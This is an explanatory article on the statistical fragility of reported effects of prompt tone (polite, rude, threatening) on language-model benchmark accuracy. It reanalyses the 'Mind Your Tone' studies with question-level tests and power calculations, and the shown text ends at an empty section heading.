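# How fragile are reported effects of prompt wording on language model performance?

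## What a prompt-wording effect is and why it can mislead

Yin and colleagues (2024) reported that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer less accurately when people address them rudely. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that rudeness makes a model more accurate.

A prompt-wording effect is a change in a model's measured performance that comes from rephrasing the prompt (the text a person gives the model) while the task stays the same. Researchers have reported such effects for politeness, insults, emotional appeals, and telling the model that it is an expert. Some of these findings have already become advice. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, note that documentation for language models now recommends giving the model an expert role.

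The two rudeness results could both be right, since the teams used different models and questions, or both could fail to replicate. Judging which is more likely requires knowing how such experiments work and where their uncertainty comes from.

### How researchers test a wording claim

A prompt-wording experiment starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, for instance, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which covers 57 subjects. Their baseline prompt was the plain question with an instruction to reply with a single letter. For the rude version, they added a tone prefix, a sentence that changes the manner of the request but not the question: "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

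A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Cai and colleagues therefore put every question to every model ten times under each wording. One pass through the whole question set is a run, and accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. If Dᵢ stands for the share of runs in which the model answers question i correctly, then over N questions the effect of rudeness is the average difference

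Δ = (1/N) × Σ (Dᵢ under the rude prompt − Dᵢ under the neutral prompt),

which researchers give in percentage points. Around it they put a 95% confidence interval, Δ ± t·s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the N differences and t is a number close to 2. When the interval leaves out zero, they call the difference statistically significant: a gap that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the wording did nothing.

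N is the number of questions here, so this is a question-level test. Other studies use a run-level test, which treats each run's accuracy as one data point. The same data can pass one test and fail the other.

### Questions, runs, phrasings and models

Researchers who report a wording effect have tested only some of the questions the benchmark might have contained, and only some of the possible runs, phrasings and models, often without mentioning it. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, is used to study how far a score from one set of conditions would carry over to others that the researcher would have accepted just as readily. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models and treats prompts, models and runs as separate sources of variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation,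 and Benchmarking*, adds questions as another source.

Running a test more times does little to make up for having too few questions. Suppose a model takes a ten-question test ten times with a neutral prompt and ten times with a rude one. It always gets six questions right and three wrong. Only the tenth question responds to the wording: the model answers it correctly in one of the ten neutral runs and in nine of the ten rude runs. Average accuracy rises from 61% to 69%. The neutral runs score 60% nine times and 70% once, the rude runs score 70% nine times and 60% once, and a t-test on those twenty accuracies gives p below 0.0001. More runs would make p smaller still, even though the whole difference comes from one question.

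If we treat each question as one data point, nine show no difference and one shows a difference of 80 points. The average is still 8 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +26, and p is 0.34.

Both calculations are correct. The run-level test addresses whether this model would do better again on these ten questions with this rude sentence, and it almost certainly would. The question-level test addresses whether the improvement would carry over to ten other questions, and a single unstable question is almost no evidence of that. In a new set, the unstable question might produce the opposite effect, and a second team could then publish the opposite finding with an equally tiny p-value.

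Real data look more like this than one would want. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two different prompts. On average a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. They split the variance of a benchmark score into two parts:

Var(score) = (1/N) × (σ² + μ/R).

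N is the number of problems and R the number of runs. σ² measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for the model, and μ measures the chance variation between attempts at the same problem. Repetition shrinks only μ/R. In these data, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that keeps randomness fairly low, so repetition might help more when outputs vary more.

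Comparing two wordings on the same questions cancels out each question's difficulty. The comparison is still uncertain because the wording affects some questions more than others, as with the tenth question in the example, and this uncertainty also shrinks only as questions are added. Zhou and colleagues estimate that they could not reliably detect a prompt effect smaller than about five percentage points with their 99 problems, and most of the disputed tone effects are smaller than that.

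*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that if a researcher takes only one output per prompt, chance variation between attempts can look like an effect of the wording. On tests like the one Zhou and colleagues used, a few runs per prompt deal with most of this problem, and after that the money is better spent on more test questions than on more runs.

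Questions that a model answers correctly under any wording create a further problem, the ceiling effect. A model that already scores 98% can gain at most two points, so the test cannot show a three-point gain even if a new wording would produce one on harder questions. Finding no difference on such a test is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. The test can still show large losses, because the score has plenty of room to fall. The ceiling effect also makes it harder to recheck old claims. When a stronger model shows no benefit from a wording that seemed to help a weaker one, the original finding may have been false, or the questions may be too easy for the stronger model.

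Of the things an experiment samples, researchers most often forget the phrasings. Rudeness covers insults, impatience, threats, sarcasm and much else, so an experiment with one rude prefix tests only one example of it. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, trace this mistake to a problem that linguists and psychologists identified half a century ago, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Even if people handle nouns and verbs equally well on some task, an experimenter who tests many people on twenty nouns and twenty verbs could find a significant advantage for nouns, and another who picks different words could find one for verbs. Both results would hold for the words tested but not for nouns and verbs in general.

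Ball and colleagues then showed how much a rewording that doesn't change the tone can affect accuracy. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 20 fruits. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% of the time when the question came after, with 500 trials for each order. A rude prefix also changes a prompt's length and opening words, so a difference between one rude prompt and one neutral prompt may have nothing to do with rudeness. Dobariya and Kumar concede in a sequel, *Mind Your Tone: Does Tone Alter LLM Performance?* (2026), that their "rudeness" rests on particular linguistic cues.

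Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni discusses a psychology experiment on whether describing a criminal's face in words makes it harder to recognise later. Researchers repeated it at 31 sites with over 2,000 people, but everyone watched the same video of the same man. When Yarkoni allowed the effect to vary between videos, by less than it varied between sites, the interval around the estimated effect widened to include zero. He argues that choices like using a single video can fill a literature with "mixed results" that each look robust on their own.

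Not every rewording moves scores by 28 points. On MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in an average score, while the terms involving prompt wording accounted for only 2.7%. Four ordinary versions of the prompt, none designed to be rude or kind, gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, a spread of 1.4 points. A one-point gain from a single tone prefix on a similar test is therefore not clearly larger than the effect of any other rewording.

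Specialists differ on how to treat models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends treating them as a random sample whenever the conclusion concerns capable language models in general. Messing treats them as fixed because researchers usually choose particular models on purpose and have no wider population in mind. The right choice depends on the claim the author wants to make. Claiming that rude prompts help a particular model requires testing only that model, but claiming that they help language models in general requires testing many.

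### Lessons from psychology's replication crisis

Psychologists encountered many of these problems first. In the 2010s, they found that a large share of their published results did not hold up when researchers repeated the experiments, which became known as the replication crisis. Vaugrante and colleagues list the causes of that crisis and suspect that several now affect research on prompts.

Small samples are the simplest of these causes. They add noise, and they can also make reported effects too large. Suppose a wording truly adds two points, but a test has so few questions that only gaps above eight points are significant. Any significant gain from that test is then more than four times the true gain. If journals and readers notice only significant results, only the exaggerated figures will circulate.

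Flexibility in the analysis is harder to see from outside. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect, where a correct test should give a false positive 5% of the time. Four ordinary freedoms each raised that rate. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised it to 9.5%, adding ten participants per group if the first result was not significant to 7.7%, optionally adjusting for gender to 11.7%, and optionally dropping one of three conditions to 12.6%. A researcher with all four freedoms would get a false positive 60.7% of the time.

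To illustrate the point, they ran a real experiment that "showed" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people almost a year and a half younger. The data were genuine, and the reported test gave p = 0.040. But their first account left out much of what they had done. They had tested 34 students but reported only 20, omitting a third group that had heard a different song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also collected about a dozen other measures, and the effect appeared only when they adjusted for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

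P-hacking means running many analyses and reporting the one that worked, and language models make it easy. A team can try ten tone prefixes in an afternoon. If none of them has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In psychology the main defence is preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this works poorly for language models, because anyone can query a released model repeatedly before committing to anything. P-hacking doesn't require dishonesty, and Simmons and colleagues attribute most of it to ambiguous decisions and a wish for a clear result.

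Publication bias affects whole studies, because only experiments that find something get written up. Simmons and colleagues admitted that their proposed remedy, disclosing every measure and condition, could not address unpublished studies.

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where available and samples large enough to detect the original effects. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions, and the average effect, as a correlation coefficient, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. If the original effects had been real and as large as published, about 89 of the repetitions should have been significant, but only 35 were. A failed repetition does not prove the first study wrong, since the second may have missed a real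 effect or differed in some condition that mattered, but it is hard to explain a shortfall of more than fifty that way.

Despite its title, that project was about replication, which means testing a claim again with new data. Reproduction means reanalysing the original data. Reproducing a prompt study can show that a run-level test made ten questions look like overwhelming evidence, or that the result depends on how the authors marked the answers. Only replication, with new questions, other rude sentences or other models, can show whether the effect exists outside the original experiment.

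Reanalyzing data can change the conclusion even when nobody has made a mistake. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe a well-known project in which 29 teams received the same data and were asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Each team had made defensible analytic choices but could reasonably have made others. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher works through all the defensible combinations of such choices and reports every result. If the effect appears under most of them, it does not depend on one lucky choice. A specification curve, which plots the estimates in order of size, makes this easy to see.

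## A 50-question test that found rude prompts work better

In October 2025, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University published *Mind Your Tone*, a short paper they called preliminary. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 84.8% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. The business press covered the finding that month. Yin and colleagues had previously found that rude prompts hurt older models' performance.

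### How the test worked

Dobariya and Kumar used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that browses the web and writes a report, to produce 50 questions in mathematics, history and science, each with four options and one correct answer. They wanted moderate to high difficulty with several steps of reasoning, but the two questions they print are school exercises. One asks how much money Jake started with if he gave half to his brother, spent $5 and had $10 left.

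The researchers put each question into five tones, making 250 prompts. Each prompt opened with the same instruction to forget the session so far and reply with only the letter of the correct answer. The tone prefix, if any, and the question followed. A script sent each prompt to GPT-4o separately and checked the reply against an answer key. They ran each tone ten times, collecting 2,500 answers in all.

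| Tone | Example prefix | Average accuracy | Average number right out of 50 | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" | 80.8% | 40.4 | 80%, 82% |
| Polite | "Could you please solve this problem:" | 81.4% | 40.7 | 80%, 82% |
| Neutral | none | 82.2% | 41.1 | 82%, 84% |
| Rude | "If you're not completely clueless, answer this:" | 82.8% | 41.4 | 82%, 84% |
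| Very rude | "Hey gofer, figure this out." | 84.8% | 42.4 | 82%, 86% |

Accuracy rises at every step from very polite to very rude. Dobariya and Kumar compared every pair of tones with a paired t-test and concluded that tone matters. Eight of the ten pairs differed significantly at the 5% level; the exceptions were very polite against polite and neutral against rude. They reported a p-value of 0.0 for very polite against very rude, meaning it was too small to show at four decimal places.

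The paper reports no correction for running ten tests. Under the Holm method, a standard correction, only the difference between polite and neutral prompts stops being significant.

### What the t-tests measured

The t-tests used ten accuracies per tone, one from each run. They compared the gap between two tones with how much a tone's score varies from run to run.

The scores hardly varied between runs. Each question on a 50-question test is worth two percentage points, so a range of 80% to 82% means that every very polite run had either 40 or 41 right answers. Since the average was 40.4, six runs must have scored 40 and four 41. In the neutral tone, nine runs must have scored 41 and one 42. A single question that GPT-4o got right about half the time would be enough to produce the very polite pattern.

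Because scores vary so little between runs, a run-level test can detect tiny differences. Polite and neutral prompts differed by 0.8 points, or four answers out of 500, and the test gave p = 0.0441. The gap between very polite and very rude prompts was two questions out of 50, roughly six or seven times its standard error by this estimate. Random word choice alone is very unlikely to have produced it.

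The t-tests cannot show whether a difference of two questions out of 50 would hold for other questions. Dobariya and Kumar chose a paired test because GPT-4o had answered the same questions in every tone, which is a good reason to pair each question's rude result with its polite result. Their test instead paired runs, but the third rude run and the third polite run, for example, are matched only by number.

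### The same gap with questions as the data

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives McNemar's test (1947) as the standard choice for comparing right-or-wrong answers to the same questions under two conditions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a version of it at Amazon to check whether a compressed model has lost accuracy.

The test uses only the questions whose result changes between the two prompts. Let b be the number that the model gets right under the rude prompt and wrong under the polite one, and c the number that go the other way. If tone makes no difference, each changed question is equally likely to fall into either group. The exact p-value is the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

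Dobariya and Kumar published averages and ranges but no results for individual questions, so any calculation here has to assume those results. As an illustration, suppose GPT-4o got 40 questions right when prompted very politely and 42 when prompted very rudely.

- If two questions changed and both favoured rudeness, the p-value is the chance that two coins land the same way up, which is 0.5.
- If eight changed, five favouring rudeness and three politeness, p is about 0.73.

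When two prompts' scores differ by two questions, the exact test gives a p-value of at least 0.5, however many questions changed in each direction. The smallest gap that could reach significance is six questions, or 12 points on a 50-question test, and only if no question changed in the other direction (p = 0.031).

A confidence interval leads to the same place. When a share P_b of questions favours rudeness and a share P_c favours politeness, the variance of the question-by-question difference is

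P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)².

If two of the 50 results changed, both in favour of rudeness, the variance of the per-question difference is 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.0384. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 95% interval is about 4 ± 5.4 points, or −1.4 to +9.4. If five results changed in favour of rudeness and three against, the interval widens to about 4 ± 11 points.

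Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they rely on a bell-curve approximation that works poorly on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed this by simulation. For a single model's accuracy on 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on this approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

In the actual test, GPT-4o answered each question ten times in each tone. Kübler and colleagues explain why putting all those answers into McNemar's test is a mistake. If a model gives identical answers in all ten runs, the extra runs add no information, but the count of changed answers grows from 2–0 to 20–0, and p drops from 0.5 to about 0.000002. They recommend first averaging each question's answers within each tone. The researcher then randomly flips the signs of the question differences many times and counts how often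 chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. With two questions that change completely and 48 that do not change, p is 0.5 again.

Most of the 4-point gap probably came from a handful of questions. The published averages could also fit a small improvement on many questions, such as twenty that each went from nine right answers in ten to ten in ten, and so many shifts in one direction would be hard to attribute to chance. But if twenty questions each went wrong one time in ten, the best and worst of ten runs would differ by about four questions. The actual difference was one question for very polite prompts and two for very rude ones.

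### How many questions it would take

How large should such a test be? The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the test will find it four times out of five. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for paired right-or-wrong answers:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

Here δ is the effect to be detected and σ² is the variance of the per-question difference in score. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For small effects, σ² nearly equals the share of questions whose answers change between right and wrong.

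Suppose that the tone changes the result on 10% of questions, 6% in favour of rudeness and 4% in favour of politeness. The effect is then 2 percentage points, and N = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,960 questions. That is about 39 times as many as Dobariya and Kumar used.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the assumption that a tone prefix changes 10% of results. If it changed only 5%, about 980 questions would be enough, and if it changed 20%, the test would need about 3,900. The 10% is roughly what Kübler and colleagues take as typical when comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself. They also found that results can change when nothing else does. When they ran the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, twice on 5,000 mathematics problems, the result changed on 328 of them, 162 in one direction and 166 in the other.

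Finding a 4-point effect takes fewer questions, about 490 if 10% of them switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes. At that rate, only five questions in a set of 50 would switch. Even if all five favoured rudeness, McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Pairing already greatly reduces the number of questions needed. With separate questions for each tone and accuracy around 82%, detecting the 2-point effect would take about 5,800 questions per tone. But researchers who plan a paired test with standard software can easily miscalculate how many questions they need. Kotawala found that three of five common tools and formulas give half the required number if the user takes the natural shortcut of multiplying the unpaired answer by one minus the correlation between the two sets of results.

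For repeated answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, extends the formula:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question under each condition. As in the formula from Zhou and colleagues, repetition reduces only the part of the variance due to chance variation between answers (σ_A² and σ_B²). It does not reduce the part due to ω², which measures how much the true difference varies from question to question. In Miller's worked example of two models on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited repetition would cut it only to 6.6.

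Repeating a test helps more in some settings than in others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs on many benchmarks and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging over repeated runs lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Dobariya and Kumar's ten runs were therefore a reasonable precaution, but their runs already agreed almost perfectly, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty was about the questions.

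### The answer key and the prefixes

Because the gap is only two questions, one or two marking errors could change the result substantially. Deep Research wrote both the questions and the answer key, and Dobariya and Kumar do not mention anyone checking the key. If the key listed a wrong answer, a model that switched from the correct answer to that one under a rude prompt would appear to improve.

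They also had Deep Research generate a separate answer for each of the 250 prompts, rather than one for each of the 50 questions. The five versions of a question should share one correct answer, but this answer key could differ between tones, so the same reply could count as right in one tone and wrong in another. Deep Research and GPT-4o also come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. Anyone repeating the study would do well to have people mark the correct answers to the 50 questions first.

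The test also didn't separate tone from length. The neutral version had no prefix, so it was the shortest, and it would have needed a bland sentence, such as "Here is the next question," to control for this. Dobariya and Kumar mention length as something to look into and connect it with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, because earlier work had suggested that prompts with lower perplexity may perform better.

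Length alone does not explain the pattern. The neutral prompts, which have no added words, should have scored best if extra words hurt and worst if they helped, but they came third of five. The rude prefixes are also not consistently shorter than the polite ones. The rude "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" has eleven words, as does the polite "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?"

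The fixed instruction blurs the tones further. It came before every question in every tone and included the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question", so the neutral prompts contained a "please" and the very rude ones contained a polite request before the insult.

Each tone also had several phrasings. The very rude examples include "I know you are not smart, but try this" and the "gofer" and "poor creature" lines. The test used 250 prompts for 50 questions in five tones, so each question appeared with only one phrasing per tone. With a gap of only two questions, it is almost impossible to tell which phrasing, if any, made the difference.

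### What the ten runs do establish

Run-level tests are appropriate when the questions tested are the only ones that matter. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance, where all that is left to measure is how much the answers vary between attempts. Kotawala likewise argues that unless the questions represent a wider population, the gap on them is a fixed quantity that needs no hypothesis test, apart from any randomness in the answers. Zhou and colleagues report their benchmark results both for a fixed set of problems and for new problems. For a fixed set, differences in difficulty don't add to the uncertainty, so an interval that pools all the runs is about twice as wide as it should be, whereas for new problems it is too narrow.

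Dobariya and Kumar's stated null hypothesis, that accuracy on "the 50-question test" did not depend on tone, fits the narrow reading. If the answer key is sound, their runs are good evidence against that hypothesis, and they support using rude wording for those exact 50 prompts on that version of GPT-4o.

The paper's conclusion that "rude tones lead to better results than polite ones" extends beyond the 50 questions tested, so the question-level calculation is the relevant one. Even that calculation may be too generous, because Deep Research did not draw the questions at random from any defined population. The same is true of most benchmarks. Treating the questions as a sample is an idealisation, but without it there is no basis for conclusions about other questions.

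The narrow claim may not be very durable either. When the pair reran the same 50 questions on GPT-4o in February 2026 for the sequel to *Mind Your Tone*, accuracy did not rise steadily from polite to rude prompts as it had before.

The paper acknowledges that 50 questions is a small set, which may limit how far the findings generalise, that it relied mainly on GPT-4o, and that multiple-choice accuracy captures only one side of performance. Its prefixes also may not cover the full range of politeness and rudeness, or how it differs between cultures. Early trials with OpenAI's more advanced o3 model gave far better scores, and the researchers suspected that stronger models might ignore tone. They advised against building hostile interfaces, whatever the effect on accuracy. The paper does not warn that its p-values apply only to repeated runs of the same questions and don't show whether the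 effect would hold on new ones.

### How the press reported it

*Fortune* covered the study on 30 October 2025 in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*. The article reported the 4-point gap and the number of questions, said that the work had not been peer-reviewed, and included the researchers' doubts about other models and their warning about uncivil language. It described one limitation as a small "sample size of responses", but the study had plenty of responses (2,500) and too few questions.

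*The Politeness Paradox*, a United Nations University blog post published the following month, went further. It put the gap at about two extra correct answers in 50 and noted that using an answer key written by ChatGPT might be circular. It still called the result statistically robust, with p-values low enough to make chance "an unlikely explanation", and described the effect as real and replicable within the study's scope. It also advised professionals to cut "please" from their prompts.

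Fortune updated its article on 22 November 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez added the pair's newer work on how much computing different tones use, and noted that GPT-4o was no longer available to most users. The headline still began with the claim that being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy.

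## The same team's later tests and the changed pattern

Dobariya and Kumar tested their finding again in two 2026 papers. The *Mind Your Tone* sequel came out in May and also appeared in the proceedings of that year's Americas Conference on Information Systems. It repeated the test on the 50 questions and added a larger test with four models and seven tones. A July paper on costs used the larger question set with new prompts. In every test, GPT-4o scored at most half a point higher with very rude prompts than with very polite ones.

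### The 50 questions again

In February 2026 the pair tested GPT-4o on the same 50 questions, with the same tone prefixes and the same instruction to reply with a single letter, again with ten runs per tone. Average accuracy was 82.2% for very polite prompts, 81.8% for polite, 80.4% for neutral, 80.6% for rude and 82.6% for very rude. Neutral prompts ranked last, after ranking third of five in the original test. The gap between very rude and very polite prompts was 0.4 points, or two answers out of 500.

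No tone's average had moved by more than 2.2 points, which is about one question. That was enough to erase the steady rise.

In the original test, very polite prompts did worse than neutral ones (p = 0.0024). In the repeat some months later, they did better than neutral ones (p = 0.023), with the same questions and prefixes. Both results are significant at the usual level, but the run-level tests measured only how consistent GPT-4o's results were across runs at the time, so they could not show whether the effect would last. OpenAI may have changed the version of GPT-4o behind the name. The marking may also have differed, since only the first paper describes a separate machine-written answer for each of the 250 prompts.

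Dobariya and Kumar also gave the 50 questions to three other models. Accuracy varied most for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, from 84% with neutral prompts to 92% with very rude ones. That is a gap of four questions, and the model gave the same results in all ten runs. Even if those four were the only questions whose results changed, McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.125.

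The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 97.2% and 99.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano between 99.2% and 99.6%. The two researchers took this to mean that more advanced models are unaffected by tone. But scores this close to 100% could hide a difference, and their larger test later found one for GPT-5-nano.

### Seven tones on 570 questions

For the larger test, they took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and added two extreme tones. The sycophantic prefixes include "You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed", and the threatening ones include "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

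| Model | Sycophantic | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

GPT-5-nano, which had seemed unaffected by tone, scored 11 points lower when the prompt contained a threat. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with threats and lowest with no prefix. GPT-4o's scores for the five original tones were within 0.3 points of one another, and only the threats made a significant difference, lowering its score by 2 points.

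The pair used run-level tests for GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with the Holm correction for multiple comparisons. Flash Lite again gave identical results in every run, so there was no variation between runs for a run-level test to use. For that model alone, they switched to question-level tests, using McNemar's test for pairs of tones and Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to several conditions.

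The choice of test matters most for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its score rose 1.3 points under threat, or about seven of 570 questions, with a run-level 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.9 points. If we assume for illustration that the threat changed the result on 5% of questions, a question-level interval would run from about −0.5 to +3.1 points, and the gain would not be significant.

GPT-5-nano's 11-point drop with the threat would be about six standard errors from zero even if the threat had changed the result on a fifth of the questions. Flash Lite's losses of 10.4 points with sycophantic prompts, 6.7 with threats and 3.9 with very rude prompts passed the question-level test, but its gains of about two points with polite, very polite and rude prompts did not.

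So extreme prefixes very probably lowered the two small models' accuracy on questions like these. It is less clear that hostility was the cause, because Flash Lite's accuracy fell more with flattery than with threats. The extreme prefixes were also longer than most of the others, and the neutral prompt had no prefix. The paper doesn't report how many replies contained no usable letter. A script looking for A, B, C or D would mark those replies wrong, even if the model had only objected to the threat.

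Dobariya and Kumar also analyzed each subject separately for Gemini 2.5 Flash and found a significant tone effect in 39 of the 57. In the most sensitive subjects, including professional law and formal logic, the best and worst tones were 18 to 23 points apart, or about two questions out of ten. Chance alone would make every subject look somewhat sensitive, because the gap between the highest and lowest of seven scores can never be negative. They acknowledge that ten questions per subject give weak statistical power.

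### Matched prefixes and step-by-step answers

Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, reused the 570-question set and the same four models but changed most of the prompt. Each tone now had a single prefix of 18 to 25 words, so that length could not explain differences between tones. The neutral condition, previously blank, now had a 20-word sentence.

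The team used a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole session, to ask the models to "show your step-by-step reasoning path" and then state a final letter. The team set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 for every model except GPT-5-nano, where they could not adjust it. They also switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning.

The earlier pattern changed again. GPT-5-nano's seven averages lay between 86.2% and 87.0%, with slightly higher scores for threats than for the neutral prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite both did best with the neutral prompt (90.1% and 88.2%) and worst with the rude one (87.7% and 85.3%). GPT-4o did best with the rude prompt (89.0%) and worst with the neutral one (87.8%), but it scored lower with very rude prompts than with very polite ones.

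All the significance tests in this paper are run-level. They gave p = 0.019 for tone in GPT-5-nano, although the scores for its best and worst tones differed by fewer than five questions. Flash Lite's runs were identical again, and this time the researchers did not run a question-level test for it.

Their error analysis makes a paired test possible, though. They found 25 questions that Flash Lite got right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the rude one. Neutral was 17 questions ahead overall, so Flash Lite must have got eight questions right with the rude prompt and wrong with the neutral one. McNemar's exact test on a 25–8 split gives p of about 0.005. That would be good evidence if they had planned this comparison, but neutral and rude are the best and worst of seven tones. A simple, strict correction multiplies p by the 21 possible pairs of tones, which raises it to about 0.10.

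Kumar and Dobariya attribute most of the 25 errors to hasty reasoning and print three examples, two of which involve faulty questions.

- One question asked for the shape of a thionyl chloride molecule. With the rude prompt the model overlooked a pair of electrons on the sulphur atom, and with the neutral prompt it made the same mistake, rechecked its work and corrected it. This example supports their account.
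- Another asked at what angle to fire a cannon from a moving truck so that the ball goes as far as possible. The truck moves at 5 m/s and the ball leaves the cannon at 50 m/s. The rude prompt produced 45° and the neutral prompt 49°, which is the benchmark's answer. Distance is proportional to sin θ × (5 + 50 cos θ), which peaks near 47°, and 45° beats 49° by about 5 centimetres in a shot of some 290 metres. The model reached 49° through an arithmetic slip.
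- The last had lost its text. All that remained was "Cultural homogenization" and four combinations of numbered statements that were missing. With the rude prompt the model replied that it could not determine the answer, and the script marked it wrong. With the neutral prompt it guessed, correctly.

### The same contrasts across the tests

The team originally claimed that GPT-4o does better with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. The team has now made that comparison four times.

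| Test | Questions | Prompts | Very polite | Very rude | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published October 2025 | 50 | Several short prefixes per tone, one-letter answer | 80.8% | 84.8% | +4.0 |
| Run in February 2026 | 50 | The same | 82.2% | 82.6% | +0.4 |
| Published May 2026 | 570 | The same style of prefix | 81.0% | 81.2% | +0.2 |
| Published July 2026 | 570 | One prefix per tone, matched for length, step-by-step answer | 88.5% | 88.2% | −0.3 |

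The last three differences are all close to zero. On 570 questions, 0.2 points is about one question and 0.3 points is about two.

For the other three models, the largest swings in the May paper involved the extreme tones. The figures below are the threatening-tone score minus the neutral-tone score, in points, on the two MMLU tests.

| Model | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
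| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

Two of the three effects changed sign and the third shrank by four fifths. GPT-4o's changed sign too, from −2.1 to +0.9.

The step-by-step instruction may explain part of the change, since a model that works through a question may be less affected by the tone of the prompt. Three of the four models scored higher in every tone in July than in May, Flash Lite by 17 points with neutral prompts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower in six of the seven tones. The prompts also differed in other ways. One of the May threats told the model "you will face your death", while the July version was a milder warning that its environment would be wiped. The neutral prompt had no added text in May and a full sentence in July, so "threatening minus neutral" does not measure the same thing in both months. The settings for randomness and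 hidden reasoning also changed, and several months may have passed between the tests.

To find the cause, the team would need to vary the prefixes, answer format and settings separately. With two versions of each, there are eight combinations, and the team has run two. Running all eight over the same few days would show which of the three the threat effect depends on. The first two rows of the GPT-4o table come closest to a clean comparison because they have the same questions, prefixes and answer format, yet the effect fell by nine tenths between them.

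### Tone and the length of answers

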